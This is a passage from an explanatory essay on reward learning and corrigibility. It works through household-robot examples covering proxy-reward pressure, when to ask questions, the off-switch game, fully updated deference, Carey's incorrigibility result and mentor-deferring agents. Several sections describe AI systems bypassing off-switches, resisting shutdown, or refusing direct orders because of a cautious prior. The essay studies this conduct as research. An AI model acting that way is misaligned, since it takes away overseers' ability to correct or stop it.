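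η × (the expected variance in true value among the best uninformed policies)

The condition makes this variance positive, so a small enough amount of pressure always helps.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible plans. In the actual house, 900 of them leave the room much as it is, for a reward of 0.5. Each of the other 100 produces a different strange result, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. Nobody knows beforehand which plan does what, so every uninformed policy has the same expected reward, V₀ = 0.451. With η = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the proxy carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information. The best β is about 35, and it raises the expected true reward by about 0.00003. Below a β of about 18, the robot does worse than the default. With no penalty, it usually picks a strange result whose proxy reward is inflated by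 noise, and its expected true reward falls to about 0.02.

We could work out the best β here only because we knew the true rewards, which a designer doesn't. The theorem gives no method for finding β from feedback. It also doesn't show that a proxy learned from a given set of answers will work, since the proof builds its proxy from the true reward. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of the true reward, while Kwa and colleagues expect the errors of real reward models to depend on the quality of the response.

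The form of the penalty may also matter. With the Rényi penalty that Zhang and colleagues propose, a response's probability grows only as a truncated power law in its proxy reward, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

A developer can lower β in steps and ask people to judge the behaviour at each one. This requires more feedback, and it is safe only if people can notice and repair the damage from the first step that goes too far.

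## When should the system ask or defer instead of acting?

A reward that the designer fixes in advance has to cover every situation a household robot might face, whereas a robot that can ask its owner needs answers only about the situation it is in. But each question takes up the owner's time, and a robot that checked before every movement would be no help.

### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected true reward of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected true reward of acting without it. If this value is greater than the reward lost by asking, the robot should ask.

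Asking can recover much of the usefulness that a robot loses by being cautious. In the earlier example, reaching across the heirloom's shelf gains 1 point if the owner doesn't mind (95%) and loses 9 if she does (5%), while going round scores 0. Without asking, a robot that maximises expected reward reaches across, for an expected score of 0.5. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it reaches across only when she doesn't mind, which raises its expected score by 0.45 to 0.95. A more cautious robot that subtracts two standard deviations from the expected reward would go round without asking and score 0, so asking raises its expected score by the full 0.95.

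Asking is worth less when the answers are unreliable. If the owner answers wrongly 10% of the time, the value of asking falls to 0.31 for the first robot. If she is right less than about 68% of the time, it falls to zero, because the robot would cross whatever she said. A question is also worthless on its own if no answer would change the plan. For example, the owner's three picks made the odds that she wants speed about 400 to 1, and one pick for slow tidying would only reduce them to 55 to 1.

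Earlier, the spread of the robot's beliefs had no effect on a plan that maximised expected reward, but that result assumes the robot can't learn more before it acts, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the value of crossing each shelf have a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for the heirloom's shelf and 0.1 for the plastic vase's. A truthful answer about whether to cross then raises the expected reward by about 0.08 points for the heirloom's shelf and by practically nothing for the vase's. If asking a question lowers the reward by 0.05 points, the robot asks only about the heirloom, even without a pessimistic rule.

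### Choosing the questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) adds a series of questions to inverse reward design, which infers what a designer wanted from the reward she wrote. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for an agent that books flights. She would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets to say so because the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, leaves during the day. Her reward reveals only that this flight is the best one. The method therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

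The researchers tested this with simulated answers to 20 questions, in a flight-booking task and a small grid. Full inverse reward design, which offers every reward function at once, did better at the start, but after as few as five questions, offering a few reward functions at a time led to better behaviour in new environments. Choosing questions actively also worked better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as uncertainty fell. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still behaved badly.

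The method picks the question with the greatest expected *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward, but this may not be the most valuable question. Suppose the owner likes her cushions arranged in one of two ways, the robot considers both equally likely, and the right arrangement is worth 0.1 points. Asking about the cushions yields 1 bit of information and 0.05 points of reward on average, while asking about the heirloom yields 0.29 bits and 0.45 points. A robot that maximises information gain therefore asks about the cushions first, even though asking about the heirloom would gain more reward.

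Mindermann and colleagues' method also can't learn about anything missing from its training environment, such as lava. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot keeps asking questions after deployment. It plans cautiously in new environments, collects them into batches, and asks the same question about every environment in a batch. In simulated grids, the original method needed about 50 questions to come close to the best behaviour. The batch method found the true reward after six, three or one, depending on the size and number of batches, but the person had to answer each question separately for every environment, which took 30, 15 and 10 answers. When each batch introduced new features, the method needed about 40.

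While the robot was still unsure, the cautious planner took more predictable routes but gave up a lot of reward. In one grid it stayed near its starting point, an example of what Liampas calls "blindness to success". The loss disappeared at about the same time as an ordinary planner became optimal, so caution mattered only until the robot had learned enough from its questions. In both studies, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. Real people might find it much harder to judge a reward function from the behaviour it produces.

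### Choosing whom to ask

If several people can answer, the most reliable one isn't always the best to ask, because the robot learns the size of a reward gap from how often people make mistakes. Suppose the robot knows that the owner's family prefer fast tidying, but not whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A person with b = 4 would pick the faster recording at least 98% of the time in either case, while a person with b = 1 would pick it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 95% if it is 3.

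Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, built a learner that chooses whom to ask by estimating how much each person's answer would improve its beliefs. In a test on restaurant recommendations with 21 simulated people, whose reliability b ranged from 0 to 4, it learned the reward more accurately over 100 questions than a learner that always asked the most reliable person. It tended to ask reliable people first, to learn which option was better, and less reliable people later, to learn by how much. The learner was given everyone's b in advance, and everyone had the same true reward, neither of which is likely in a real family.

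### The off-switch game

The robot can also announce its plan and let the owner decide whether to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but only the person knows what that reward is. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* uses the older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Let U be the true value to the owner of the robot's planned action. The robot can act at once and bypass its off-switch, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait for the owner's decision. A rational owner lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so averaging over the robot's beliefs gives

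E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. At the heirloom's shelf, waiting is worth 0.95 and crossing at once is worth 0.5. The gain of 0.45 equals the value of the question, because the owner's decision gives the robot the same information as an answer would.

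The table shows how this gain depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's reliability. In the last column, the owner decides according to the standard model with b = 1.

| Chance that crossing is harmful | Cross at once | Wait, rational owner | Wait, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

With a rational owner, the gain from deferring shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. With b = 1, the owner stops almost every harmful reach, but she also stops 27% of the harmless ones. Once the robot puts the chance of harm below about 2.9%, the value lost to these false alarms exceeds the value of her protection, so it bypasses the switch. This is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child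 an off-switch.

If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the chance that the owner lets the action go ahead, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her decision follows the action's value. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if overrides happened at random. With a rational owner and the heirloom's shelf, the formula gives 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 points, as found earlier.

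In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer can't solve the problem by exaggerating that uncertainty. Exaggeration did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's preferences with a machine-learning model. When the person makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if the model represents uncertainty.

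The game also assumes that the owner knows enough to judge the plan. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a result by Garber and others that private information can lead even a robot with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, if only the robot saw someone move the heirloom into a cupboard, it knows that the owner would be pressing the switch needlessly.

### When the robot stops learning

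Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this incentive lasts only while the robot has something to learn from the owner, a problem known as *fully updated deference*. The robot could watch her until it has learned all it can and then bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, in which the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

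*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because the AI is unsure only of the colour, it has a reason to ask about that but no reason to listen when people object to the paperclips.

Defenders of assistance games reply that a robot which has learned its owner's true reward will override her only when she is making a mistake. This is a good reply if the robot's model of her is right and its prior includes her true reward, but the paperclip AI's prior does not include its owner's true reward.

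A robot can also run out of useful evidence while it is still uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that seeing a nearly perfect person act once may leave the robot less than 100% sure of their true goal, because the same action can be best for two goals. Suppose the owner goes round the shelf. If she cares about the heirloom, this is her only good route, and if she doesn't, it is one of two equally good ones. If the robot starts out 50% sure that she cares, seeing her go round once raises that to only two thirds. If both routes were equally good under either goal, the robot would learn nothing from watching her and would need to ask a question instead.

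### A fault in the program

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. In one game, an action is worth either 2 points or −50 to the person, with equal probability. The robot has a 10% chance of a sign error that makes it value the same action at 2 or 54, so a faulty robot takes the action whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games. These losses average 2.5 points per game, more than the 2 points that the person could gain at best. Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because ignoring it has a higher expected value for the faulty robot.

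Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. In the bottom row of the table, the robot is certain that crossing is harmless, so it treats any attempt by an imperfect owner to stop it as a mistake, whether or not its certainty is justified.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the switch, the person can get 0.9 points on average by ordering a safer action worth 1 point and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But a faulty robot may find a route on which nobody can press the switch. Heavily rewarding shutdown makes even a working robot shut down instead of doing its job. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore requires that a robot neither block nor cause its own shutdown. Carey also tries giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the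 switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a design that gives the rest of the system no reason to remove or avoid it. He suggests this is feasible but doesn't provide such a design.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes separating deference from the task reward. The system has five utilities, for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The design ranks them so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that the system accepts correction in a one-round off-switch game, and extends the guarantee to longer tasks in which the system has learned each utility imperfectly. The incentive to defer then depends on the designer getting the deference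 utility nearly right, rather than on the system being uncertain about what people want.

### Obedience with the wrong features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders. If the person sometimes gives a bad order and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better than one that always obeys. But as it learns, it comes to obey only the orders it agrees with.

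In the researchers' simulations, the true reward depended on ten features. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with exactly those ten, and it still did better than if it had obeyed every order. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

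They also find an advantage of maximum likelihood, which gave absurdly large reward gaps earlier. If the learner caps the size of the estimate at a large enough value, the robot follows the person's first order whenever some possible reward would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses the MAP estimate or the posterior mean may not follow it. Under the earlier cautious prior for newspapers (mean −2, standard deviation 1), a single order to move one raises the MAP estimate only to about −1.2, so the robot refuses. A prior that protects heirlooms can therefore make the robot ignore a direct instruction.

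Milli and colleagues use the first-order property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how many of them it would have followed if each had been the only order it had received. If the proportion is well below 100%, the robot probably lacks an important feature, so it goes on obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

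Carey describes an error that the check would miss. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action, it predicts every order correctly, passes the check, and then carries out the bad version each time.

### Handing over to a mentor

Michael Cohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describes an agent he designed with Marcus Hutter that can hand control to a human mentor at any step. It keeps probabilities for many *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. At each step, it does the following:

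1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a threshold set by the designer.
2. It scores each of its possible policies by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest score.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn.
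4. It hands over if the mentor's figure is higher than its own score plus a random positive amount. It also hands over if its own score is zero.

Suppose crossing the shelf is worth 0.6 if the owner doesn't mind and 0.1 if she does, and going round is worth 0.5 either way. With a threshold of 90%, the agent needs only the model in which she doesn't mind, which has a probability of 95%, so its own plan is to cross. With a threshold of 96%, it has to include both models, so its own plan is to go round. In an unfamiliar house, every plan might score only 0.1 under some plausible model. If the agent expected the mentor to earn 0.5, it would let the mentor act unless the random amount was at least 0.4.

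The guarantees require the true environment to be among the agent's world-models. The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its chance of handing over to the mentor falls toward zero. The safety guarantee covers events that have never happened before. For any limit on how hard an event is for a computer to recognise, a designer can choose the world-models and a threshold that make it as close to certain as they like that the agent will never directly cause the event unless it has already happened. If the event does happen, the mentor caused it the first time.

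The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on how complex a description of the disaster would be, not the description itself. But the guarantee covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Cohen notes that "the agent takes an action that will eventually cause the event" is also an event, but it may be more complex and need a higher threshold.

Cohen acknowledges that no computer could run the agent as described, and that practical approximations might lose the guarantees. With a higher threshold, the agent also needs more observations before it acts and is less likely to do better than the mentor. He says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a threshold high enough for people to trust it. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah goes further and says that such an agent may end up always deferring. The proof that handovers become rare doesn't remove this concern, because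 it applies to the long run and the agent might defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait.

### Assistance games at scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of everything the person might want. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, a method that works in a much larger setting. An assistant helps a person build a structure in the computer game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for a good plan, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

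The assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. A system can therefore give useful help before it knows exactly what a person wants, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. But players can remove a misplaced block, so a wrong guess does little harm. The results measure how much the assistant helped, so they aren't evidence that it would leave an off-switch alone.
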